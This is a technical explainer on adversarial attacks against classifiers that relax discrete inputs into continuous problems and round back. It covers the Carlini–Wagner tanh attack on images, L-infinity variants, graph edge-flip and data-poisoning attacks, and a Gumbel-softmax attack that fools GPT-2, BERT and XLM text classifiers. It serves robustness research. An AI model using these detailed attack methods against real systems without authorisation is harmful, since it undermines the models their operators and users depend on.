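# Relaxing discrete adversarial perturbations into continuous optimisation and rounding back

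## Discrete inputs and the idea of relaxing and rounding

Relaxing and rounding is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model err when the input can take only certain values. For example, a pixel in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, a word comes from a fixed vocabulary, and a link between two accounts in a social network either exists or doesn't. Many of the strongest attacks rely on calculus, which needs quantities that vary smoothly, so the attacker treats the input as continuous, finds a good change, and then converts the result into something the system will accept. Researchers use the same method to test models for robustness. Their tests make a model look weaker than it is if they count inputs that no file could hold, and stronger than it is if the attacks stop working after conversion.

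The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The models are mostly classifiers, which compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. The gradient of a score is the list of its rates of change, one for each coordinate of the input. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient and use it to find which direction to change every coordinate at once.

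Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The L0 norm counts the coordinates that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. If three grey pixels change by 2, 2 and 1 levels, the L0 norm is 3, the L2 norm is 3 and the L-infinity norm is 2. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. The distortion is the size of the change under whichever norm the attacker chooses.

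### The attack as a discrete problem

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, C for the label the classifier assigns, and D for the set of inputs that are actually allowed. The attack is then:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to C(x′) ≠ C(x) and x′ ∈ D

This is the untargeted form, where the attacker accepts any wrong label rather than seeking a particular one, as in a targeted attack. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) present it in *Walking on the Edge* alongside a related problem, in which the attacker fixes the distortion in advance and minimises the probability of the correct label.

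The condition on the label has no useful gradient because a label changes abruptly. The usual remedy is to work with logits. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin loss, which takes the correct label's logit, subtracts the largest logit among the other labels, adds a constant κ, and sets negative results to zero. The margin is the amount by which the largest wrong logit exceeds the correct one. It changes gradually, and the loss is zero exactly when it is at least κ.

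What remains is the condition x′ ∈ D, and D looks different for different kinds of data.

For images, D is a lattice, the grid of points whose coordinates are all whole numbers from 0 to 255. NIST's taxonomy describes images as a continuous domain in which gradient methods apply directly, which is true of the arithmetic inside the network but not of the image file. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction precise by splitting an image classifier into a normaliser, which converts integers into real numbers (one common version divides by 255 and subtracts a half), and a network, which accepts any real numbers. An attack on the network alone yields what the paper calls a real adversarial example, but only an integer adversarial example can be stored as an image.

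In text, each position in a sentence holds one of the V words or word fragments in a vocabulary. A one-hot vector represents this choice with V entries, which are 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all the others. A sentence of n words is a stack of n such vectors. Distance is harder to define for text than for pixels because, as Guo and colleagues note, inserting the word "not" is a single edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

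In attacks on a graph's edges, the variables are binary. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, assign each pair of nodes a variable that is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise. A flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. A graph of N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 of these variables, and the attacker's budget caps their sum. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, drop the fixed budget because nodes differ in robustness, so a single budget is too small for some nodes and larger than necessary for others. They instead look for the fewest flips that make the model misclassify a given node. This is the problem displayed above, with flips as the distortion.

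### Why neither a gradient step nor a full search will do

A gradient step of −0.37 moves a pixel from 130 to 129.63, which an 8-bit image file cannot store. A step from a one-hot word vector might give nine tenths of one word and one tenth of another, and a step on an edge variable in a graph might give three tenths of a flip. This happens because partial derivatives are real numbers, and nothing in their computation makes the steps land on allowed values.

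Rounding after every step can erase the step. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang and colleagues calculated this effect for a step in a random direction on a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. They found that almost nothing survives rounding if the step's L2 length is below about 0.1. Such an image has 268,203 coordinates, so a step of length 0.1 moves a typical coordinate by about 0.0002, while rounding to the nearest level discards any movement smaller than half a level, or about 0.002. The next iteration then starts from the same image as the last one.

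The other obvious idea is to try every allowed input. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) observes that whole-number inputs leave a finite set of candidates, where real-valued inputs leave an infinite one, and that a defender can exploit this by coarsening the input. For an ordinary photograph, though, the finite set is still far too large for an attacker to search. Carlini and Wagner report that they could make Inception v3, a standard image classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Even an attacker who knew this in advance and searched only those bits would face 2^268,203 candidates, a figure with more than 80,000 digits, because the image contains 268,203 numbers with two options for each.

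Some searches need less computation, such as a greedy attack on a graph that repeatedly flips whichever single edge helps most. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on minimum topology attacks, call this approach myopic because it misses flips that would help only in combination with later ones. Making the problem continuous is attractive because a single gradient computation covers all coordinates.

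### Relaxation, rounding and the two kinds of loss

Relaxation replaces a discrete set of allowed values with a continuous set that contains it. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 255 become the interval from 0 to 255, and the pair {0, 1} becomes the interval from 0 to 1. The set of one-hot vectors becomes the simplex, which consists of all non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1 and has the one-hot vectors as its corners. A relaxed solution is called fractional if any of its coordinates is not one of the allowed discrete values.

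The model also has to accept fractional inputs, as image networks already do. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. Given a point in the simplex, Guo and colleagues instead feed the model a weighted average of the embeddings. The original model is defined only at the corners, where this average is the embedding of a single word, so the relaxed model matches the original on every real sentence.

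The relaxed problem can also favour many partial edge flips, which the discrete problem does not allow. When every entry in a vector of edge flips is 0 or 1, the number of non-zero entries, the sum of the entries and the squared L2 length are equal. They can differ when entries are fractional. Ten edges flipped by 0.1 each give ten non-zero entries, a sum of 1 and a squared length of 0.1. A cap on the sum therefore counts these ten partial flips the same as one whole flip, so the optimiser can spread the change thinly over many edges.

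Rounding is any rule that turns a relaxed solution into an allowed discrete one. For pixels, *DMS* (2024), which studies image attacks that fail once the image is saved, lists rounding up, dropping the fraction, and going to the nearest integer. The rule can also be random. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026), which concerns logical constraints rather than attacks, relaxes variables that must equal −1 or +1 to the interval between them. It then sets a variable with relaxed value a to +1 with probability (1 + a)/2. Xu and colleagues similarly treat each edge's fractional value as the probability of flipping that edge, draw several random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

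Attacks on datasets can use the same method as attacks on model inputs. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who deletes or duplicates records. Each record has an integer weight equal to the number of copies kept, so 0 deletes it and 1 leaves it unchanged. The paper relaxes the weights to non-negative real numbers, optimises them by gradient descent, and projects the result back to integers, because a dataset cannot contain a fraction of a record.

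The relaxation gap is the difference between the best relaxed objective value and the best discrete one. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses the term for the distance between the bound from a relaxed problem and the true integer solution. In a minimisation problem, the relaxed optimum can never be worse than the discrete one, because the relaxed set still contains every discrete point. The gap depends only on the problem and the chosen relaxation, so no rounding rule can shrink it.

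The gap between the relaxed optimum and the best discrete solution can be zero. In the satisfiability paper, the relaxed objective at any point equals the average of the discrete objective under random rounding from that point. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so no relaxed point has a lower objective than the best discrete solution. Neural networks do not have this form in general, so an attacker cannot assume the gap is zero.

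The rounding loss is how much the objective, or attack success, worsens when a particular relaxed solution is rounded. It depends on where the optimiser stopped and on the rounding rule. In Bu and colleagues' terms, it appears when the network labels the real-valued image differently from the image obtained by converting it to integers and renormalising.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by whole numbers of grey levels, d1 and d2. The attack succeeds if 3·d1 + d2 is at least 3.5, and the attacker wants to minimise the squared L2 length of the change, d1² + d2².

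The relaxed problem allows d1 and d2 to be any real numbers. The shortest vector from the origin to the line 3·d1 + d2 = 3.5 is perpendicular to the line, so it has the form (3t, t). Substituting this into the equation gives 10t = 3.5, so t = 0.35 and the relaxed optimum is (1.05, 0.35), with squared length 1.225. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest integer gives (1, 0).

| Change (d1, d2) | Score 3·d1 + d2 | Succeeds? | Squared length |
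|---|---|---|---|
| (1.05, 0.35), relaxed optimum | 3.5 | yes, but not allowed | 1.225 |
| (1, 0), nearest rounding | 3 | no | 1 |
| (1, 1), integer optimum | 4 | yes | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | yes | 4 |
| (2, 1), rounding both up | 7 | yes | 5 |

The relaxation gap is 2 − 1.225 = 0.775, so any successful whole-number attack on this model has a squared length at least that much greater than the relaxed solution's. The rounding loss under nearest rounding is different, because the score drops from 3.5 to 3 and the attack stops working. The squared length also falls, from 1.225 to 1, so reporting only the size of the rounded change would make the failure look like an improvement. Rounding both coordinates up preserves the attack but raises the squared length to 5, although a successful whole-number attack needs only 2.

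Random rounding does better here. Let d1 become 2 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 1, and let d2 become 1 with probability 0.35 and otherwise 0. A single draw fails about 62 per cent of the time, but it gives the integer optimum (1, 1) with probability 0.33, and ten draws include the optimum at least once about 98 per cent of the time. This works because there are only two coordinates; with hundreds of thousands, ten draws cover a negligible fraction of the possible roundings.

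Nearest rounding fails because the relaxed optimum sits exactly on the boundary. It sits there because minimising distortion pulls the solution back towards the original input until the success condition stops it. *Constrained Graph Diffusion for Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a general version for rounding by threshold. Its guarantee that the rounded point still meets the constraints holds only if the relaxed point has enough slack to absorb the displacement from rounding. An attacker might therefore require a higher score than necessary. In this example that works only crudely, because the rounded answer stays at (1, 0) for any required score from 3.5 up to just under 5, then jumps to (2, 1) just above 5. No required score produces (1, 1).

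With a real classifier, the relaxed problem is more complicated than a straight line and a circle, and gradient descent may stop at a local optimum. The relaxation gap is usually unknown because the best discrete attack is unknown. The rounding loss is easy to measure by comparing the attack's success rate before and after rounding. It can be large. Bu and colleagues found one attack whose success rate fell from 100 to 10 per cent.

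### Staying in range is not the same as being discrete

Attackers often keep a relaxed solution within its limits by a change of variables: they write the input as a function of a new, unconstrained variable and optimise that variable instead. For pixels the function is usually tanh, which maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1. Carlini and Wagner set the scaled pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w. When w = 0.2, the pixel is about 0.599, or 152.7 on the 255 scale, which is within bounds but not an integer.

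Softmax does the same for words. Applied to the numbers 2, 1 and 0, it returns roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is a valid point in the simplex but doesn't correspond to any word. Softmax never returns an exact one-hot vector for finite inputs. Both functions keep values in the relaxed set, but the restriction to the discrete set inside it has to be handled separately.

An attacker can handle discrete inputs in four ways. The first is to solve the continuous problem and round once at the end, as Carlini and Wagner do with pixels. The second is to optimise a probability distribution over word choices and sample sentences from it until one fools the model, as Guo and colleagues do for text. The third is to use a penalty for fractional values, or some other pressure during the optimisation, to push the relaxed solution towards integers or one-hot vectors before rounding. The fourth is to search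 only among discrete points, as Bu and colleagues do in their attack on image classifiers, which makes rounding unnecessary.

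## Solving the continuous problem and rounding once: the tanh substitution

Rounding once at the end suits images because a pixel's 256 levels are so close together that rounding should do little damage to the attack if the continuous attack is good enough. Carlini and Wagner made the strongest case for this approach with an attack that minimises L2 distortion. They scale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and ignore the 256 levels during the optimisation. The one remaining restriction, that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, is called a box constraint in optimisation.

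### Three ways to stay inside the box

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, left the box to the optimisation algorithm. They used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, in a version that accepts a lower and an upper bound for every variable. As Carlini and Wagner present it, the attack solves:

minimise c·‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′), subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

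The loss is small when the network gives x′ the attacker's target label, and the weight c controls the penalty for distance. The attack repeats the optimisation with different values of c to find the closest image that gets the target label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the method as reliable but too computationally demanding at the time for training a model on adversarial examples, because the training loop would have to run a constrained optimisation repeatedly.

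Most optimisers used with neural networks, including Adam, don't accept bounds. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each coordinate. Carlini and Wagner tried Adam, plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three gave solutions of the same quality, but Adam reached them much faster. They compared three other ways to handle the box so that they could use Adam.

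Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves any pixel outside the box back to the nearest limit. Carlini and Wagner object that this interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Suppose a pixel sits at its upper limit with an upward velocity of 0.05. The gradient then reverses and contributes 0.01 downwards at each step, while the optimiser keeps 90 per cent of the old velocity. The velocity falls to 0.035, 0.0215 and 0.009 before it turns negative, so the pixel stays at the limit for three steps after the gradient reverses.

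Clipping lets the variable leave the range [0, 1] but passes the network a clipped copy. It replaces f(x + δ), where δ is the change to the image and f is the loss, with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). This doesn't disturb the optimiser's state, but it creates regions where the loss is flat. If a variable has drifted to 1.3, the network receives 1, and would still receive 1 if the variable dropped to 1.2. The derivative of the loss with respect to that variable is therefore zero, even if a pixel value of 0.9 would make the attack more effective. Because the formula clips only the input to f, the distance term still pulls the variable back towards the original pixel, but that pull does not depend on the classifier.

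The change of variables from the previous section writes each pixel as:

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

and optimises w, so the optimiser needs no bounds and no correction. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids getting stuck at the extremes, although the slope of tanh also shrinks towards zero there.

Reproducing a pixel x requires w = arctanh(2x − 1), which is infinite when x is 0 (pure black) or 1 (pure white). Most pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are pure black. Carlini and Wagner avoid the division by zero by using a scale slightly larger than one half. Another option is to multiply 2x − 1 by 0.999999 before applying arctanh. A black pixel then starts at w ≈ −7.25 with a value of 0.0000005, which rounds back to 0.

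### The complete L2 attack

With the substitution in place, the attack has no constraints left:

minimise ‖(tanh(w) + 1)/2 − x‖² + c·f((tanh(w) + 1)/2)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, and t is the target label. The weight c now multiplies the loss instead of the distance. The loss f is a logit difference, the targeted version of the margin loss described earlier. It keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner use in their main attacks, f stops falling as soon as the target's logit equals the largest of the others. They recommend larger values for making examples that also fool other models.

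The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from several random points near it to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum.
2. For a trial value of c, run 10,000 steps of Adam on w.
3. Adjust c by binary search and repeat, 20 times in all, looking for the smallest c that still reaches the target label.
4. Convert w to pixels, multiply by 255 and round each to the nearest whole number.
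5. If rounding has damaged the attack, search greedily among whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time.

The search over c alone takes 200,000 Adam steps from a single starting point. Carlini and Wagner say their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, but take at most a few minutes per image. The slower attacks produce much smaller distortions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the mean L2 distortion for the easiest wrong label was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear.

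The last two steps matter because these distortions are so small. A distortion of 0.17, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, is about 0.8 of a grey level per value. For the Inception v3 network, Carlini and Wagner report a mean of 0.32 when any wrong label will do, which is 0.16 of a level if spread evenly over 268,203 values. Rounding to the nearest level would erase an even change of that size, but actual perturbations are uneven, so part of the change survives. The older fast gradient sign attack shifts every pixel by the same amount, about 25 levels at a setting of 10 per cent, and Carlini and Wagner observe that rounding rarely changes its success rate.

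They count an attack as successful only after rounding, and report that the greedy search never failed for any of their attacks. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, nearest rounding fails at (1, 0). A search that picks the largest gain in score would then move to (2, 0), while one that picks the smallest successful change would find the optimum, (1, 1). Carlini and Wagner's description doesn't specify which rule the search uses. Their method includes a small discrete search, which starts from a point that the continuous optimisation has brought close to a solution.

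### Tanh against clipping and projection

Carlini and Wagner tested the three box methods on 1,000 random MNIST instances, combining each with seven loss functions and using Adam throughout. They measured the best case, where the attacker takes the easiest wrong label, the average case, where the target is random, and the worst case, where it is the hardest label to reach. For the logit-difference loss, the best of the seven, the mean L2 distortions were:

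| Target label | Tanh | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Average case | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Worst case | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Every combination in the table had a 100 per cent success rate. Clipping needed 12, 18 and 24 per cent more distortion than tanh in the three cases. Projection matched tanh in the best case and needed about 2 per cent less distortion in the other two. The results are means without any measure of spread, so projection's lead could be noise, but they don't support the idea that tanh finds closer examples than projection. Adam uses momentum, so this was also a fair test of the fault Carlini and Wagner found in projection, and the fault had little or no effect on distortion.

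The results with the other losses are similar. With cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's softmax probability, projection beat tanh in all three cases (2.31 against 2.46, 4.11 against 4.35 and 7.37 against 7.76). With a loss based on the difference between softmax probabilities, tanh succeeded on only 18 per cent of worst-case targets, compared with 40 per cent for clipping and 53 per cent for projection. Overall, tanh beat clipping with the losses that worked well, but it did not beat projection by a meaningful margin with any loss.

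The attack's strength depends much more on the loss. Carlini and Wagner found a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst of their seven functions, which they attribute to how each loss changes between the original image and the adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost linearly along that path, while its probability stays near zero and then climbs steeply. For a loss built on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end, where the loss far outweighs the distance term. The logit difference keeps the two terms in proportion throughout the search.

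Defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's logits much larger, gives further evidence that the loss matters most. The larger logits push the softmax probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients vanish in ordinary computer arithmetic. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the mean size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. L-BFGS with cross-entropy failed on these networks, but it no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner switched it to the logit-difference loss and left its handling of the box constraint unchanged. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, likewise attribute the Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage over L-BFGS to its better objective.

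### Adding a limit on the change to each pixel

The same substitution can also enforce an L-infinity budget, a cap ε on how far any pixel may move, but Carlini and Wagner didn't use it this way. They first tried putting the L-infinity norm in the objective, but it penalises only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, the optimiser alternates between them, reducing one change while the other grows. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 each time all the changes fall below it.

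Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, built the cap into the change of variables. Each new pixel x′ must satisfy two conditions:

x − ε ≤ x′ ≤ x + ε and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

Both hold exactly when x′ lies between a = max(x − ε, 0) and b = min(x + ε, 1). Since tanh(w) runs from −1 to 1, multiplying it by half the width of this interval and adding the midpoint gives:

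x′ = ((b − a)/2)·tanh(w) + (a + b)/2

Setting a = 0 and b = 1 recovers the original formula. For a pixel at level 250 with a cap of 8 levels, the interval runs from 242 to 255, with midpoint 248.5 and half-width 6.5. Starting at w = 0 would move the pixel to 248.5 before the attack began. Starting at 250 requires tanh(w) = 1.5/6.5, so w ≈ 0.235. For a pixel at level 100, the interval runs from 92 to 108, and w = 0 gives exactly 100.

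In general the starting value is arctanh((2x − a − b)/(b − a)). Liu and colleagues add a different offset to w, −arctanh((a + b − 1)/(b − a)), and report that it speeds up the search slightly. The printed formula may contain an error, because it starts every pixel at mid-grey and is undefined whenever mid-grey lies outside the pixel's interval.

When ε is a whole number of levels, rounding keeps each pixel within the budget, because a and b are then allowed values and the nearest level to any point between them is also between them. A budget of 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale is 17.85 levels, so rounding can push a pixel outside it. For example, a pixel moved from 100 to 117.7 is within the budget, but it rounds to 118, which is slightly outside.

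Liu and colleagues also dropped the distance term, since ε already limits the change, which removed the need to search for c. They compared their attack with their own run of Carlini and Wagner's on three data sets. Both succeeded every time, with these mean results on the 255-level scale:

| Data set and cap | Largest change: tanh on [0, 1] | Largest change: tanh on [a, b] | L2: tanh on [0, 1] | L2: tanh on [a, b] | Seconds: tanh on [0, 1] | Seconds: tanh on [a, b] |
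|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 52 levels | 146.4 | 48.1 | 532.5 | 778.2 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 levels | 11.6 | 5.6 | 107.6 | 194.5 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, 2 levels | 12.1 | 1.5 | 384.0 | 363.5 | 79.80 | 4.27 |

The smaller maximum changes and larger L2 distortions on the first two data sets are expected, because each attack does better on the quantity it controls. The ImageNet result is odd, because an attack that ignores L2 distance should not beat one that minimises it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the binary search doesn't always find a suitable c. Carlini and Wagner's own average for random targets on the same network was 0.96, or about 245 on this scale, so the version in this comparison probably didn't perform as well as the attack can.

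### How the substitution spread

Later attacks used the same formula in quite different methods. Zhao and colleagues used it in the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones. They keep two copies of the image. The first is used to control the distance from the original, and for the L2 norm an explicit formula gives its best value at each round. The second must fool the classifier and keep its pixels in the valid range, so they write it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w with Adam. A third variable tracks the difference between the copies and is used to push them together. The tanh formula guarantees valid pixels only for the second copy, but the first also has valid pixels once the two agree.

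*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (Liu and Lyu, 2024) uses the interval version to craft images on one model that fool another. Its formula for the change to a pixel is written differently from Liu and colleagues' but is equivalent. Because the attack takes steps in w rather than in pixel values, it needed a new step size. The attacks it was compared against move pixels by 0.007 per step, a tenth of the 0.07 cap. Liu and Lyu use a nominal step of 1.0 in w, which shifts a pixel by about 0.053 from the middle of the interval. In their tests, smaller steps weakened the attack and larger ones brought no clear benefit.

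Images that Liu and Lyu's attack made on a ResNet-50 network fooled a DenseNet-121 network 90.8 per cent of the time, against 76.6 per cent for the best competing attack. They justify tanh by citing the flat spots that clipping can cause, but their attack also mixes regions of transformed images and adapts its step sizes. Their experiments vary the step size, the cap and the mixing but never replace tanh with clipping or projection, so the improvement is little evidence that the substitution itself helps.

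### Whether tanh gives larger gradients

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, which attacks object detectors by making them report a mass of false detections, give a different reason for choosing tanh. They write that it generally produces higher gradients than alternatives such as the sigmoid and arctan functions, and that the optimisation should therefore converge faster. Calculus is enough to check the first part. Scale each function to run from 0 to 1, and take its slope as the rate at which the pixel changes with w:

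| Function | Pixel value | Slope at mid-grey | Slope where the pixel is 0.99 | Slope at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | (tanh(w) + 1)/2 | 0.50 | 0.0198 | 0.035 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.105 |
| Arctan | 1/2 + arctan(w)/π | 0.32 | 0.0003 | 0.064 |

Tanh has the steepest slope at any given pixel value. At a given w, however, the sigmoid is steeper than tanh when |w| is greater than about 1.06. Comparing slopes at the same pixel value makes more sense because the attack starts from a known image.

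Even then, tanh's advantage over the sigmoid comes only from the scale of w, because (tanh(w) + 1)/2 is exactly the sigmoid of 2w. Plain gradient descent with tanh follows the same path as it would with the sigmoid at four times the learning rate. For Adam, which largely cancels the scale of the gradient, the factor is two. An attacker could make the gradients larger still by using tanh(10w), but would then have to lower the learning rate to match.

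As a pixel approaches black or white, the slope of arctan falls with the square of the pixel's distance from that limit, while the slopes of tanh and the sigmoid fall in proportion to the distance. Tanh therefore has an advantage over arctan on images with many very dark or very bright pixels.

### The substitution in attack libraries

Attack libraries use the substitution in routine robustness testing. The documentation of adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a PyTorch library, gives Carlini and Wagner's objective and the tanh formula. It describes c, which weights the loss, as a parameter for the box constraint, which tanh already enforces. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark reads the lower and upper limits from the model and converts the image to tanh space and back, with a code comment that the result "will be close but not identical" to the original. The attack in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*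 takes the limits as settings, with defaults of 0 and 1.

The default settings allow much less searching than Carlini and Wagner's. The PyTorch library uses a fixed c of 1 and 50 steps of Adam. An older MindSpore release (*Source code for mindarmour.attacks.carlini_wagner*) allows 5 rounds of binary search and 1,000 iterations. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations, and found that Adam came within 5 per cent of its optimum in the first 1,000 only 92 per cent of the time. A model may therefore withstand one of these attacks at its default settings only because the search stopped too early.

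## Optimising a probability distribution and sampling from it

Rounding to the nearest value works for pixels because grey levels are ordered and close together, but a vocabulary has no such order. Suppose an optimiser ends with weights of 0.5 on "good", 0.3 on "awful" and 0.2 on "long". Choosing "good" discards the other half of the weight, which may be what made the attack work. The attacker can instead treat the weights as probabilities from the start and look for a distribution whose samples tend to fool the model. Every sample is a real word, so sampling replaces rounding.

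### Softmax, Gumbel noise and temperature

Give each of the V options an unconstrained score θ. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

πⱼ = exp(θⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(θᵥ)

An attacker could draw a word from these probabilities and compute the model's loss on it, but gradients can't pass through the draw. A tiny increase in one score either leaves the drawn word the same or changes it, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero wherever it exists.

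Gumbel-softmax separates the randomness from the scores. For each option, draw a number uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), known as Gumbel noise. If the attacker adds the noise to the scores and picks the largest total, option j wins with probability exactly πⱼ. Gumbel-softmax replaces "pick the largest" with another softmax:

π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

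Once the noise and the temperature T are fixed, the output is a smooth function of the scores, so gradients can pass through it. Jang, Gu and Poole published the formula in 2016 as Gumbel-softmax, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh published it the same year as the Concrete distribution.

Here is one draw for three options with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
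| Softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Uniform draw u | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel noise g | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| Score plus noise | 1.81 | 2.50 | 0.37 |
| Relaxed draw at T = 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Relaxed draw at T = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

The noise happens to put option 2 ahead. Lowering the temperature moves the draw towards a corner of the simplex but doesn't change which corner. Over many draws, option 1 has the largest entry 67 per cent of the time at any temperature. By contrast, dividing the scores by 0.1 before applying plain softmax gives option 1 a probability of 0.99995, leaving almost none for the other two options.

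Choosing the temperature is a compromise. At T = 1 the model receives blends of words that no real sentence contains, while at T = 0.1 its input is close to a real sentence but the gradients are usually tiny.

### The attack on text classifiers

Guo and colleagues built their attack on this formula. Its targets are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained here to classify text. For a sentence of n tokens (words or word fragments), the attacker optimises a matrix of scores with one row for each position and one column for each vocabulary entry. The attack runs as follows:

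1. Set every score to 0, except the original token's score in each row, which starts at 12 or 15.
2. Draw ten relaxed sentences with Gumbel-softmax.
3. Replace each relaxed token with the weighted average of the token embeddings, and compute the classifier's margin loss.
4. Add one penalty for unnatural wording and another for departing from the original meaning.
5. Update the scores with Adam, and repeat from step 2 for 100 iterations in total.
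6. Draw ordinary sentences from the final probabilities until one fools the classifier or 100 draws have failed.

A small change in the starting score can greatly change how often a sampled sentence matches the original. GPT-2, one of the models attacked, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A score of 12 makes the original token about 160,000 times as likely as any single alternative, but there are so many alternatives that its probability is only 76 per cent. Sampling a 20-token sentence would then leave it unchanged about once in 200 attempts. With a starting score of 15, the original token has a probability of 98 per cent, and the sentence stays unchanged about 74 per cent of the time.

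The wording penalty comes from a second language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for an ordinary token is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. The penalty for a relaxed token is the average of the penalties for the words it blends, weighted by each word's share. For example, a blend of 0.7 of a word with a penalty of 2 and 0.3 of a word with a penalty of 5 has a penalty of 2.9. The meaning penalty uses BERTScore, which represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on its context. BERTScore matches every original token to the most similar token in the new sentence and gives rare words more weight.

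Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2, XLM and BERT, using 1,000 test inputs for each task. DBPedia and AG News involve sorting articles by topic, while Yelp and IMDB involve deciding whether a review is positive. Accuracy fell as follows, in per cent:

| Data set | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2 to 5.2 | 99.1 to 7.6 | 99.2 to 7.1 |
| AG News | 94.8 to 6.6 | 94.4 to 5.4 | 95.1 to 2.5 |
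| Yelp | 97.8 to 2.9 | 96.3 to 3.4 | 97.3 to 4.7 |
| IMDB | 93.8 to 7.6 | 87.6 to 0.1 | 93.0 to 3.0 |

On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76–85 per cent to 1–14 per cent.

These figures measure the best of up to 100 draws. If each draw had a 5 per cent chance of fooling the model, and the draws were independent, at least one of 100 would fool it 99.4 per cent of the time. The table therefore shows that the final distributions contain adversarial sentences, but not that a typical draw is adversarial. The figures are a fair measure of the model's weakness if the attacker can test the draws privately, but they would overstate the danger from someone who gets one attempt.

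The penalties also don't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In one MNLI example, the first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these are available. The attack changes "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration to "varying assigned value" in the second sentence. The model's prediction changes from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is arguably the right answer for the new sentence. Guo and colleagues count this as a success because they check only whether the prediction changed. They report a similarity above 0.8 in most cases, measured with a separate sentence encoder, but a sentence can lose a negation and still score well on similarity.

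Sampling doesn't guarantee a valid input either. A classifier usually receives raw text and splits it into tokens itself, so it may not recover the tokens the attack chose. If the attack chooses "jui" and "cy", for example, the classifier might split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated all their accuracy figures after splitting the text again. An attacker can also keep sampling until the classifier's tokens match the chosen ones.

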